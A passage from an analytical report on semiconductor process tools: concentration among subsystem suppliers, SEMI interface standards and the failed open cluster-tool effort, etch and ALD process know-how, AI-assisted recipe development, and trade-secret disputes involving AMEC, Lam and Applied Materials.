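| Electrostatic chucks | Shinko, NGK, TOTO and Kyocera (Japan), plus toolmakers' own production | No reliable figure | U-Precision |
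| Ceramic chamber parts | Kyocera and NGK (Japan), CoorsTek (US) | No reliable figure | Kematek |

VAT's share of vacuum valves is close to the Netherlands' 79% share of all lithography scanners. Process tools as a group have many suppliers, but VAT supplies most of the valves used across brands.

Many toolmakers rely on the same subsystem companies. Applied Materials and Lam are both major customers of Advanced Energy and MKS. Ultra Clean and Ichor, also American firms, build gas-delivery systems and earn most of their revenue from the same two toolmakers. A shutdown at one of these suppliers could delay etch tools from competing companies at the same time. During a surge in demand, long waits for parts could slow every toolmaker.

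EUV scanners also rely on this supplier network. VAT makes valves and Edwards makes pumps for EUV machines, and Trumpf makes both the EUV drive laser and power supplies for plasma tools.

Concentration among subsystem makers helps new companies enter the etch market, because they can buy good valves and power supplies and focus on their own chamber and process. But it makes it harder for a country to build an independent supply, because a foreign government that controls a few subsystem makers can restrict every toolmaker in that country. An exclusive supplier like Zeiss blocks both new entrants and independent supply.

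### How far China can replace foreign subsystems

The United States has used this leverage since October 2022, when it began requiring licences for many American parts that go into Chinese-made chip equipment. In December 2024 it added NAURA to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to sell NAURA American goods. Japanese and European suppliers must follow their own governments' rules, and American rules can also cover some products made abroad. China also has leverage through rare earths, which go into the magnets in ASML's systems. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on them in early 2024.

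Every subsystem in the table has at least one Chinese maker, but their products can't necessarily replace the best foreign parts. Chinese suppliers have progressed furthest in machined metal parts, gas piping and simpler ceramics. They also make pumps that work well in cleaner steps, such as pumping air out of the chamber through which wafers enter the tool. Pumps for etching and deposition are harder to make because they must survive corrosive gases and the powder that some reactions leave behind.

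Advanced power supplies, mass-flow controllers, valves and electrostatic chucks are harder to replace. The best power supplies combine several frequencies and switch the plasma on and off in very short pulses, which lets engineers control the ions more precisely. A mass-flow controller has to deliver the same amount of gas after months of use, and a valve has to open and close millions of times without shedding particles. The most advanced chucks control the temperature separately in many small zones. Chinese firms make all these types of parts, but foreign firms still lead at the high end.

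No reliable public figure gives the Chinese share of each subsystem by value. Toolmakers' claims about domestic content can mislead, because a Chinese-assembled power supply may contain foreign transistors and control chips. A percentage based on the number of parts would be even less informative, since a tool could be 95% Chinese by that measure and still require an imported power supply.

Replacing these subsystems still looks easier than replacing the core of an EUV scanner, which needs all its main parts to meet the required standard at once. A Chinese toolmaker can install a domestic pump, keep buying foreign valves and replace those later. Each sale gives the parts maker some income and operating data.

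## Do cluster designs and interface standards make process tools easier to copy?

Interface standards make process tools somewhat easier to copy, but they don't cover what happens inside the process chamber, which is the hardest part to duplicate. With the standards, a newcomer can connect an etch or deposition tool to a fab at modest cost, and specialist firms sell much of the hardware that moves wafers through the tool. In 1989 a group of American firms tried to create an open market in which chipmakers could combine chambers from different companies in one machine, but toolmakers never widely adopted the standards for it.

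### From carrier to chamber and back

Wafers arrive at a cluster tool in a closed plastic box called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod), which usually holds 25 of them. The FOUP sits on a load port, a shelf at the front of the tool with a mechanism that opens the box. A robot in an enclosure of filtered air behind the load port moves a wafer from the FOUP into a load lock, a small chamber with one door to the air and another to the vacuum. The outer door closes, and pumps lower the pressure to match that of the transfer chamber in the middle of the tool.

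A second robot, inside the transfer chamber, picks up the wafer and turns to face one of the process chambers. The process chamber must first clear out any toxic gas and reach the same pressure as the transfer chamber, according to *Modular architecture for semiconductor wafer fabrication equipment*, a patent filed in 1998. A valve then opens, the robot puts the wafer inside and withdraws, the valve closes, and the chamber runs its recipe. Afterwards the robot moves the wafer to another chamber or back to the load lock, and the front-end robot returns it to its FOUP.

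Toolmakers had two reasons to group chambers like this. Identical chambers can share loading equipment while working in parallel, and different chambers can carry out consecutive steps on a wafer without exposing it to air, which oxidises some surfaces. *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology* (Langlois, 1998) reports that Applied Materials had shipped 800 to 900 of its Precision 5000 cluster tools by 1992. About 40% of them were set up for consecutive steps and the rest for parallel work.

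Most of the equipment around the chambers is generic. The load ports, robots, load locks and valves do the same job whether the chambers etch or deposit. Many chambers also need the same cooling water, compressed air and non-toxic gases, such as argon and nitrogen.

The process chamber itself is specific to one process or a small family of processes. Its shape, lining, gas supply, power supply and wafer chuck all affect the result. One manufacturer may have more than 20 types of chamber, each needing its own combination of gases, fluids and power, according to the patent on Google Patents.

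### What the SEMI standards fix

The trade association SEMI publishes standards for wafer carriers, for the software link between a tool and the factory, and for the connections between modules in a cluster tool. A module is a self-contained unit, such as a process chamber with its own controls.

SEMI (1997) set the main dimensions of the FOUP, the wafer carrier, in standard E47.1. SEMI's E62 (1997) covers the tool's side of the door mechanism. E63 covers the joint between the load port unit and the rest of the tool, so a toolmaker can buy the unit from a specialist and bolt it on. These standards apply to both process and metrology tools for 300-millimetre wafers, the size that leading-edge fabs use.

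The software link has two main layers. SEMI's E5 standard, known as SECS-II, defines the messages that a tool and the factory's computer exchange. E30, known as GEM, defines when to use each message and how the tool should respond. Together, the two standards, usually called SECS/GEM, let the factory's computer choose a recipe, start it and collect alarms and measurements without custom software for each brand of tool. E30 covers only behaviour visible through the communications link, so it doesn't help anyone write a recipe that etches a straight hole.

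SEMI's E21 standard (1991) specified how a process chamber attaches to a cluster tool's transfer chamber and the height at which wafers pass between them. E20, E22, E24, E25, E26 and E38 covered other aspects of the connection.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI E47.1 | Dimensions of the FOUP | Inactive, still valid |
| SEMI E62 | Tool side of the FOUP door mechanism | Inactive, still valid |
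| SEMI E63 | Joint between load port unit and tool | Current (2023 revision) |
| SEMI E30 | Tool's behaviour over the link to the factory | Current (2025 revision) |
| SEMI E21 | Joint between transfer chamber and process chamber | Inactive, still valid |
| SEMI E22 | Space the robot arm needs inside a chamber | Inactive, still valid |
| SEMI E20 | Electrical power and emergency shut-off | Withdrawn 2010 |
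| SEMI E24 | Safety interlocks on the valves between modules | Withdrawn 2010 |
| SEMI E25 | Access to modules and their utility connections | Withdrawn 2004 |
| SEMI E26 | Floor space for modules around a central robot | Withdrawn 2004 |
| SEMI E38 | Communication between modules | Withdrawn 2007 |

300-millimetre fabs still run on FOUPs even though the FOUP standard is "Inactive", so that status doesn't show that a standard has fallen out of use. Withdrawal is stronger evidence of disuse, and SEMI has now withdrawn five of the seven standards for joining modules. The loss of E38 matters most because, without shared messages, a chamber from another company might fit the transfer chamber but couldn't exchange commands with the rest of the tool.

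Even the complete set would have left the process itself unspecified. E21 places no requirements on what is inside a module. Neither does E166, a similar standard that SEMI later wrote for 450-millimetre wafers, a size that never reached volume production.

### The attempt at an open cluster tool

In 1987, Applied Materials launched the Precision 5000, a closed system in which one central computer controlled every chamber through Applied's own hardware and software. According to *Competition through Institutional Form* (Langlois, 2004), even the largest of Applied's smaller American competitors could not offer a multi-module tool on its own.

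On 30 March 1989, representatives of 11 of these companies, including Lam Research and Novellus, met in Fremont, California, to draft a common standard. At one of the meetings, the organisers asked who represented a robotics firm. Nearly everyone raised a hand, because each company had developed its own wafer-handling robot, although many would have preferred to buy one.

The group called its design the Modular Equipment Standards Architecture (MESA). Each module would have its own computer and piping and would follow shared rules for connecting to the others. In Langlois's example, a chipmaker could buy a CVD chamber from company A, an etch chamber from B and a robot from C, and pay D to assemble and guarantee the whole tool. If company E then developed a better CVD chamber, the chipmaker could replace A's. It could also keep the robot and replace only the outdated chambers when it moved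 to a new generation of chips.

In May 1989 Applied offered to open up the Precision 5000 as a rival standard to MESA. It pointed out that chipmakers already had about 300 of the machines with 1,000 chambers, while MESA existed only on paper. But the Precision 5000 depended on its central computer, so Applied would have had to redesign it before other companies' self-contained modules could work with it.

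The MESA group joined SEMI that September and became the Modular Equipment Standards Committee (MESC). Applied voted against the mechanical standard in June 1990, arguing that a robot with the proposed size and reach would be less reliable. Supporters of the standard disputed this. Applied agreed to follow the MESC communications standard in 1994, but observers expected it to keep its own mechanical design.

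The open design won a substantial share of the market. Sales of tools built to the MESC standards exceeded $1.5 billion in 2003, according to Langlois. As a group, their makers ranked second to Applied and ahead of Tokyo Electron in comparable cluster tools. But Novellus had 48.5% of those sales and Lam had 33.2%, so two companies accounted for 82% of a market that was meant to suit many small specialists. Lam bought Novellus in 2012.

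Langlois also wrote that most cluster toolmakers other than Applied followed the MESC standards at least in part. Four years later, Van der Meulen, Petraitis and Pannese (2008) reported in *Tool-to-Tool Interface Standardization* that toolmakers had not widely adopted E21, E22 or E26, whereas the standards for carriers and load ports had saved the industry a lot of money. Both accounts can be right, because a company that followed only some of the rules might still be unable to accept another company's chamber, and the move from 200- to 300-millimetre wafers had forced everyone to change dimensions. Van der Meulen and colleagues worked for BlueShift, which made wafer-handling equipment and stood to gain from more standardisation, but SEMI's withdrawals support their account.

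### Why integrated toolmakers kept their lead

In 2004 Langlois judged that the advantages of open and closed designs were roughly balanced. His reasons therefore explain why the open design didn't take over the way it had in personal computers, but they don't show that it was bound to lose.

The main reason is that a chipmaker needs someone to guarantee the whole tool. If wafers come out of a four-company machine with particles on them, each supplier can blame the other three. The guarantor has to send engineers quickly, and it needs a reputation valuable enough that customers trust it to do so. Early supporters of MESC hoped that independent firms, possibly aerospace companies, would take on this role, but none became established. Lam and Novellus usually guaranteed their own tools, and some large chipmakers, such as IBM and Texas Instruments, did the work themselves.

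A company with a closed design can also change both sides of an interface at once. For example, Applied gave its later tools a different wafer opening from the Precision 5000's without needing a committee's approval. This freedom is most useful while processes are changing quickly, because engineers can't yet know what a chamber will require from the rest of the tool.

Some companies that began by assembling other firms' modules gradually learned to make their own. Open standards helped CVC Products, of Rochester, New York, enter the market, and in 1992 it announced a cluster tool with components from seven other companies. By 1994 CVC could supply everything itself except the wafer-handling robot and the module controllers.

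Supplying chambers for another company's closed platform was risky. Peak Systems agreed to provide a rapid heating chamber for Applied's Precision 5000, and its work on that chamber was of little use with any other machine. Peak later sued, and in 1993 a California court ordered Applied to pay $420,000 for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. The court accepted that Applied had been secretly developing its own version and had used the contract to speed up that work.

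Toolmakers can get many of the benefits of modularity without opening their machines to rivals. A patent on Google Patents describes modules that exchange simple commands, such as "Index to Next Wafer", and handle the details themselves. This lets a manufacturer test each module before final assembly and redesign one without changing the others. Lam and Novellus also paid other companies to make large parts of their tools. Lam went from 4,300 employees in 13 buildings in 2001 to about half as many employees in four buildings in 2004. Novellus bought its major subassemblies but kept system design, final assembly and testing in-house.

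Applied has since opened its platform a little. Its Vistara platform accepts chambers from Applied and its partners, according to Applied Materials (2023), but a newcomer needs Applied's agreement to attach one. A Vistara system holds four to 12 process chambers, and Applied Materials' *Vistara Platform* promotes it as a way to run several consecutive steps under vacuum in one machine.

### Does modularity make entry cheap?

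The case for cheap entry has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard interfaces let a newcomer make one module and leave the rest to others.
2. Fabs can mix modules from different vendors.
3. Entry is therefore cheap.

A newcomer can make one module and buy other parts of the tool, but it generally has to sell and service the complete tool. The rules for connecting to a fab are public, and SEMI sells the E30 document to non-members for $380. Tom Chang of Asyst Technologies, which sold wafer-handling equipment, wrote that toolmakers compete mainly on their process technology and increasingly leave wafer handling to specialists. Asyst stood to gain from that trend, but Novellus also told its investors that it bought robotics from outside suppliers. A newcomer can therefore concentrate on the chamber, but it generally can't sell the chamber by itself because the leading toolmakers control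 what attaches to their machines.

Fabs can easily mix whole tools, but they rarely mix chambers from rival vendors in one tool. A fab can put a Chinese etcher next to an American one and send the same wafer carrier (FOUP) to either. This helps a newcomer, which can offer a tool for one undemanding step without asking the fab to change anything else. A chipmaker that replaced one chamber in an open cluster tool would still have to repeat at least part of the tool's qualification. Langlois acknowledges this, though he expects the swap to be cheaper than replacing the whole tool.

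Reliability is another reason not to mix chambers from different suppliers in one tool. If a wafer has to pass through six chambers in turn, and one failure stops the sequence, each chamber must be 98.3% reliable for the whole tool to reach 90%. If a newcomer supplied one of the six and it was only 90% reliable, the whole tool would drop to about 83%, because the other five chambers would sit idle whenever that one failed. A separate tool from the same newcomer would reduce output less, since the fab could route wafers around it.

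Clustering can make it harder for new vendors to enter the market. If an established vendor combines four consecutive steps in one vacuum system, a newcomer that has matched only one of the four chambers can't replace the tool. It would have to match the other three or persuade the fab to break up the sequence and expose the wafers to air.

Even if both premises were true, entry could still be expensive. Standards lower the cost of connecting a chamber, but not of developing one that works, which depends heavily on recipe knowledge. Market shares support this distinction. In 2003, Applied had 84% of the PVD market but only 27% of etch, where Tokyo Electron and Lam both had larger shares. The same SEMI standards were available for both types of tool, so they can't explain why the PVD market was so much more concentrated.

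Valves are probably the best example of standards helping new suppliers. Before MESC, each toolmaker used its own valve design, and VAT dominated the business. According to Langlois, a standard valve then emerged, two American companies took some of VAT's customers, and prices fell dramatically. But VAT still has most of the vacuum valve market, so the standard evidently didn't stop one supplier from dominating, although that market may be broader than the one Langlois describes.

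### How a scanner differs

Scanners meet factory standards too. SEMI wrote E30 for all semiconductor manufacturing equipment and mentions steppers, a type of lithography machine, alongside etchers. Wafers normally reach a scanner through a coater/developer, which accepts the same FOUPs as other tools. The automation company Brooks says in *Interface Automation* that every EUV scanner in operation uses its equipment to load reticles. A rival scanner maker could therefore buy or copy many of the outer connections, much as a new etch company can.

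A new etch company has less to get right before it can sell anything than a new scanner company does. It needs one type of chamber that works well on one step, plus a fairly standard machine around it, while a scanner company has to get all its main parts up to specification together. ASML does assemble its scanners from large modules made in different places, but a chipmaker can't buy the optics from Zeiss and the stage from another supplier.

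A process chamber has the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing the gas flow or pressure alters the plasma, which changes both the etch rate and the heat reaching the wafer, so engineers can't perfect each part separately. Cluster designs limit this difficulty to one chamber at a time, which is an advantage over the scanner, but they don't make the chamber itself easier to develop.

Modularity helps newcomers less with inspection and metrology tools. These tools use the same FOUPs and factory software, but the core of an optical inspection tool is a single measuring system whose light source, optics, stage, sensor and software have to work together. A newcomer can buy the load port and front-end robot but still has to develop most of what the customer is paying for.

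## How much of a process tool's value is know-how that cannot be bought?

Know-how probably explains most of the gap between a leading tool and a newcomer's for the hardest steps, such as etching the deepest holes in memory chips, but it matters much less for undemanding steps. Toolmakers don't publish how much of a tool's value comes from hardware and how much from knowledge, so this judgement rests on the physics, on experiments in recipe development and on what happened when engineers changed employers. A rival can hire people and buy parts, but it has to collect much of the data it needs from its own chambers.

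### How a plasma cuts a straight hole

In an etcher, electrons collide with gas molecules and break them into ions, which are charged, and radicals, which are uncharged but react easily. An electric field pulls the ions almost straight down onto the wafer. Radicals drift in all directions, so on their own they would tend to etch sideways as well as down.

Engineers etch holes in silicon dioxide with gases that contain carbon and fluorine. The fluorine combines with the silicon, the carbon combines with the oxygen, and the products leave as gas. According to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), the carbon and fluorine also form a Teflon-like film that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Ions keep clearing this film from the floor but mostly miss the walls, so the hole gets deeper without getting much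 wider. The walls bow outwards if the film is too thin, and a film that is too thick clogs the opening or stops the etch. Engineers can add oxygen to thin the film, but oxygen also wears away a carbon-based mask.

The recipe also has to control selectivity, the ratio of the rates at which the plasma removes two materials. A memory hole passes through hundreds of alternating layers of silicon dioxide and silicon nitride, so the etcher should remove both at similar rates while sparing the mask. The carbon film grows differently on each material, and *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (2025) identifies this difference as a key influence on selectivity.

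Researchers are still measuring the basic reactions in etching. In *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials*, Karahashi, Ito and Hamaguchi (2026) fired one type of ion at a time at different films. At 1,000 electronvolts, fluorine, chlorine and bromine ions removed silicon dioxide at about a third of the rate for silicon, with silicon nitride in between. At low energies, ions that combined silicon with one of these elements stopped etching and deposited silicon instead. Etching produces such compounds, which return to the surface and affect the reaction. The team could not fully explain why silicon dioxide behaves differently from the other two materials, so engineers can't calculate a recipe from theory alone.

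Deep, narrow holes etch more slowly because radicals have to bounce between the walls to reach the bottom. Karahashi and colleagues note that only about 1% of radicals reach the bottom of very deep holes, so ions do most of the etching there. The etch products also have to travel a long way back out.

Toolmakers have responded by chilling the wafer, which speeds up the etch at the bottom and reduces unwanted etching of the walls. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*, Tokyo Electron uses hydrogen fluoride gas and found that adding a small amount of a phosphorus compound makes it react faster. Lam Research has used a different chemistry in each of its three generations of cold etcher and hasn't disclosed the current gases. A rival that took one of these machines apart would still have to work out which gases to use.

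### A hole 100 nanometres wide and 10 microns deep

3D NAND is flash memory that stacks its storage cells vertically and connects them through deep holes. Cold etchers can make these holes up to 10 microns deep through an opening 100 nanometres wide, so the depth is 100 times the width. Less advanced chips need shallower holes. For example, Semiconductor Digest gives a depth of 5–6 microns for a 128-layer chip.

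The hole's profile can deviate by only 10 nanometres over its full 10-micron depth, according to a Lam executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. A small tilt quickly uses up this allowance, because the bottom of the hole shifts sideways by the depth times the tangent of the tilt angle.

| Tilt from vertical | Shift at 5 microns deep | Shift at 10 microns deep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01° | 1 nm | 2 nm |
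| 0.06° | 5 nm | 10 nm |
| 0.1° | 9 nm | 17 nm |
| 0.5° | 44 nm | 87 nm |
| 1° | 87 nm | 175 nm |

A tilt of 0.06 degrees therefore uses the whole allowance at a depth of 10 microns. The bottom of a hole that leaned by one degree would lie entirely outside the area beneath its opening. Tapering is just as serious, because walls that leaned inwards by 0.3 degrees on each side would meet before reaching the bottom.

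The etcher has more than 30 adjustable settings that affect this shape. Just 30 settings with three possible values each would give about 200 trillion combinations. Engineers typically test around 100 when they develop a process, according to Kanarik and colleagues, so they need a good idea of which ones to try.

### How atomic layer deposition works

In each cycle of atomic layer deposition (ALD), the tool lets in a precursor, a gas whose molecules attach to the wafer until they fill the available sites. It then purges the chamber, lets in a second gas that reacts with the attached molecules, and purges again. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes the engineer's task as finding the shortest doses and purges that still give full growth in each cycle.

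The self-limiting reaction makes ALD forgiving, but only once each dose is long enough. For a simple process with perfect purges, Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gives the growth per cycle as:

growth = G × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) ÷ (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

Here G is the full growth per cycle, t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two doses, and k₁ and k₂ measure how quickly each gas fills the surface. If k₁ is 5 per second, k₂ is 4 per second and both doses last one second, the film grows at 98% of the full rate. If k₁ falls to 1 per second, the same recipe gives only 62%, and the finished film is more than a third too thin.

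The values of k depend partly on the gas's pressure and how readily its molecules stick, so a recipe that works in one chamber can fail in another that delivers the gas differently. Longer doses would fix the problem but would slow down an already slow process. If the purges are too short, the two gases mix and the film keeps growing during the dose, which removes the main advantage of ALD.

Choosing the precursor requires a different kind of knowledge. The molecule has to evaporate, reach the wafer without breaking down, react with the surface and leave no harmful residue. Some choices are well known, such as trimethylaluminium and water for aluminium oxide. In one test that Yanguas-Gil reviews, language models averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the request named the gases, but 0.82 when they had to choose the gases themselves. They did worse on chemistries that are rare in the literature or seem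 counterintuitive, such as using an oxidant to grow a pure metal. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher, but the results suggest that published work is a less reliable guide to unusual materials.

### Why identical chambers need matching

A chipmaker wants every chamber that runs a given step to produce the same result, so that it can send a wafer to whichever one is free. Chambers of the same model don't automatically match, because their parts differ slightly in size, their power supplies may deliver slightly different power to the plasma, and each chamber changes as its lining wears and films build up on its walls.

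Engineers therefore match the chambers. They run the same recipe on test wafers in each one, compare the results, and adjust the hardware or settings until the differences are small enough. They have to check again after cleaning a chamber or replacing parts.

The edge of the wafer is especially sensitive. *Characterization of an Etch Profile at a Wafer Edge* reports experiments in which holes near the edge tilted much more when the wafer edge was 3.0 millimetres high than when it was 0.6 millimetres high. Etchers have a focus ring around the wafer to keep the plasma even at the edge, but the ring wears down with use, so the tilt can change over time.

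Matching chambers is a large job in a big fab. If each of the 350 etchers in Castellano's example had four chambers, the fab would have 1,400 to match. A rival that dismantles one etcher can measure the parts, but it won't learn how much each dimension can vary or which adjustment compensates for wear. An established vendor can learn this from tools in its customers' fabs. Lam already has 1,000 cold-etch chambers in 3D NAND production, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

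### Developing recipes before production

Toolmakers and chipmakers start working on new process steps years before a factory needs them. In March 2026, when volume production was just moving to the 2-nanometre generation, IBM (2026) announced a five-year agreement with Lam to develop materials and processes for generations below 1 nanometre. The two companies had already worked together for more than a decade, including on early 7-nanometre and gate-all-around processes.

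When a chipmaker and a toolmaker develop an etch step together, the chipmaker typically sets the target dimensions and provides wafers with the right films on them. The toolmaker's engineers try different recipes and hardware. Both sides study the results and may decide to change the mask or the films instead of the etch. By the time the chipmaker formally approves tools for production, the toolmaker may have years of data on that step, while a newcomer may be seeing it for the first time.

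But joint development also gives the chipmaker much of the knowledge. The chipmaker knows the targets, the wafers and often the final recipe, so it can help a second supplier catch up if its contracts allow. It has good reason to do so if it wants lower prices or a local supplier.

### Engineers against algorithms

In 2023, Kanarik and eight colleagues, all employed by Lam, roughly measured the value of experience. They turned process development into a game in which people and algorithms competed to etch a deep hole in silicon dioxide on a simulated wafer.

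Players chose values for 11 settings, including gas flows, powers, pressure and temperature. The simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole, and a player won by getting all six within the target range. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of winning. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. Lam estimated these prices from its actual costs.

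Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time and tested about four recipes per batch. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at the same time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

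The three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of past results and uses it to choose the next test. They started with no information about etching and first tested 32 random recipes. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped almost every run that reached $105,000 without meeting the target. They let one run continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

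The team then gave the algorithms some of the winning engineer's data and a narrower range of settings to search. This helped even when the engineer handed over to the algorithms at the earliest of five points.

| Algorithm | Runs that beat the engineer, starting alone | Runs that beat the engineer, with the earliest handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |

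All three algorithms did best when the engineer handed over at the third point. The median total cost with the third algorithm was then $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent alone. Handing over later cost more because the engineer was paying for fine-tuning that the algorithm could do more cheaply.

The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. The algorithms did not use the pictures, and they tested only one recipe per batch. Each recipe therefore cost $2,000, while an engineer who averaged four recipes per batch paid $1,250 per recipe. At that lower price, the $739,000 run would still have cost more than $450,000, so the rules don't explain most of the gap.

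The game was also much simpler than real development. It covered one etch step, and the simulator reproduced real trends only qualitatively. The team deliberately left out the variation and drift over time that occur in real wafers and chambers. The $105,000 benchmark came from one engineer's single attempt.

The cost of tests doesn't look like the main barrier to entry. At $105,000 per step, a chip with 200 plasma steps would need $21 million of experiments, about 1% of Lam's annual research spending. This estimate assumes the newcomer already has a machine that can meet every target, and it excludes chamber matching and raising yield. Still, skilled people and access to a chipmaker's real wafers seem scarcer than money for experiments.

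### AI for recipes in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems can build on existing knowledge. Semiconductor Engineering reports that in 2025, engineers at the Taiwanese memory maker Macronix used AI to tune 33 settings for a 3D NAND hole with data from only 25 real wafers. They adapted a pretrained model and used expert knowledge to limit some of the settings. The new recipe made the holes more regular and removed an electrical fault that the distorted holes had caused.

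Language models can also plan experiments. Yanguas-Gil connected agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to a simulated ALD reactor and asked them to find good dose times. The agents often needed five to 25 experiments and reported success in all but one run. But when both gases reacted slowly and the agents began with very short doses, they stopped at an average of 86–92% of full growth. The chosen doses also varied considerably between runs.

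In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent agent worked with a real machine. Its task was to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with a target thickness of 6.85 nanometres per pair. With the laboratory's existing calibration, the thickness of each pair was 20% off target. People measured the result, and a separate AI session supervising the work passed the data to the agent. The error then fell to 2.26%, and to 0.79% after another round. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Fable 5.1.

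The 20% error has no clear cause. The laboratory had changed its control software, and the team never ran a new recipe written by a person for comparison. But the experiment shows how much written records can omit. The laboratory's best earlier sample had no recipe or log, and three amendments to the agent's instructions added process knowledge that the calibration record lacked. Penkov and colleagues observe that such calibration data are specific to each laboratory and are held partly in the operator's experience.

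AI can also turn experience into rules that people can share. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes rules that researchers drew from an algorithm's experiments with gallium oxide films. A person who followed them needed 58 runs to nearly match the algorithm's result, and later beat it. A company can teach such rules to new staff, but a departing employee can take them to a competitor.

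AI probably reduces the value of general experience more than the value of private data. In the Lam game, the best partnership cut the expert's costs by half. If junior engineers could also halve their costs, they would roughly match a senior engineer working alone, which would help a newcomer with inexperienced staff. But established toolmakers have more real results for correcting their models. In *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, Lam is already promoting a calibrated simulation of memory chips that it says finds the causes of failed chips with less wafer testing.

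### How know-how leaks

Hiring is the most direct way to get another company's experience. Gerald Yin worked for both Lam and Applied Materials before founding AMEC in Shanghai in 2004, and AMEC hired other former Applied employees. Applied sued in 2007, accusing AMEC of systematically stealing trade secrets.

In May 2009 a federal court in California threw out a clause in Applied Materials' employment contracts that gave the company the rights to related inventions employees disclosed within a year of leaving. The court considered the clause an unlawful restriction on changing jobs, according to Foley & Lardner's *Enforceability of Assignment Provisions Against Former Employees*. The trade-secret claim remained, but Applied and AMEC settled in January 2010. According to Applied Materials (2010), they agreed to own the disputed patent families jointly, and AMEC paid an undisclosed sum. Ke,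 in *Chinese IC equipment maker AMEC wins lawsuit against Lam Research*, counts the case as an AMEC victory, but the payment makes it look more like a compromise.

Lam had less success when it sued AMEC in Taiwan in 2009 over patents on two etcher parts, a focus ring and a confinement ring, which keeps the plasma in place. Lam had lost both cases for good by July 2012, according to AMEC (2012). The authorities found the focus ring patent invalid because the idea wasn't new or inventive enough.

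AMEC also sued Lam in Shanghai in 2010 for obtaining its trade secrets. In a final ruling in June 2023, the court ordered Lam to pay damages and destroy one technical document and two photographs. Pan reported the case in *Shanghai high court rules in favour of AMEC in its IP dispute* before the court had published its verdict, so these details come from AMEC. The order to destroy the material can't have protected much know-how, because it came 13 years after AMEC sued and covered so few items.

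The dispute with Veeco, an American toolmaker, involved machines that deposit crystal layers, mostly for LEDs. In 2017 Veeco sued AMEC's supplier SGL Carbon and won a temporary American ban on SGL's shipments of wafer carriers. AMEC then won a ban on sales of a competing Veeco machine in China. Veeco (2017) says the Chinese court gave it no notice and didn't hear its side on infringement. In January 2018, Chinese customs held two Veeco machines and the patent office declared a Veeco patent invalid. Semiconductor Today's *Veeco, AMEC and SGL settle MOCVD wafer carrier patent litigation* (2018) reports that all three companies settled the next month on undisclosed terms.

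Chinese-owned companies also accuse American ones of taking their secrets. Applied sued Mattson, which Beijing E-Town owns, in 2022 over former Applied staff, and Mattson countersued in 2023, according to Evertiq (2025). E-Town then sued Applied in Beijing for 99.99 million yuan. China IP Law Update's *Beijing E-Town (Yitang) Sues Applied Materials for Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports E-Town's claim that Applied hired two Mattson employees and disclosed E-Town's plasma technology in a patent application. There are no reports of a ruling yet.

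Know-how could also leak through customers and service engineers, because a toolmaker's staff work inside competing chipmakers' fabs. In 2010, Applied settled with Samsung over allegations that Samsung's manufacturing data had reached its rival Hynix through Applied. The deal gave Samsung three years of rebates on equipment purchases, according to Semiconductor Digest (2010). The secrets in this case were Samsung's, but the same engineers also know how the tools behave.

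A patent gives its owner a legal right in exchange for publishing the invention, so toolmakers usually keep recipes secret. A patent can still protect a ring or valve, which competitors could examine anyway, but it may not survive a legal challenge. The Korean company PSK broke Lam's monopoly on bevel etchers, which clean the edge of a wafer, and supplies them to the memory maker SK hynix. PSK challenged six of Lam's patents and had five declared invalid, but Korea's Supreme Court upheld the sixth. Lam's case over that patent was still open in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Lam Research, PSK Clash Over Bevel Etcher Patent* (2026).

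### How long the advantage lasts

These cases suggest that lawsuits can delay a determined competitor or make it pay, but rarely stop it. The cases may understate the power of patents, because smaller companies that gave up early don't appear in the record.

AMEC kept growing during its disputes and became one of five etch suppliers for TSMC's 7-nanometre lines, according to Ke. Yet Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied had more than 90% of the etch market around the time of the 2023 ruling. Their process knowledge is a likely reason, along with their service networks and the cost of approving a new tool. Hiring experienced people evidently helped AMEC enter the market, but didn't give it everything the leaders knew.

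The advantage should last longest in steps that chipmakers keep changing. 3D NAND makers introduce a new generation every 12 to 18 months, so a newcomer may learn to etch one generation's holes just as its customers move on to deeper ones. On older processes the requirements stay the same, so a newcomer has time to catch up. Frequent changes also make some old knowledge obsolete, which could help a newcomer. Tokyo Electron launched its first cold etcher in 2023, and it and Lam now dominate that business. But Tokyo Electron was already one of the world's leading etch companies, so its success is weak evidence about a start-up's chances.

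A newcomer can also learn one etch step at a time, for a few thousand dollars per batch of experiments, which it can't do with an EUV scanner. An etch company's bigger problem is persuading a leading chipmaker to share its wafers and targets. Export controls make this easier for Chinese toolmakers by giving Chinese fabs more reason to help them.

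## How long does a new supplier take to qualify at the leading edge?

A new etch or deposition tool usually takes one to three years to win approval for one production step. A company takes much longer to establish itself at the leading edge, because it has to repeat this work for each step, each customer and usually each chip generation. AMEC announced TSMC's approval of its 5-nanometre etchers 14 years after its founding, and that approval probably covered only a few steps. A newcomer also needs a chipmaker willing to test its tool, and that decision now depends on export controls as well as engineering.

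### From demonstration to repeat orders

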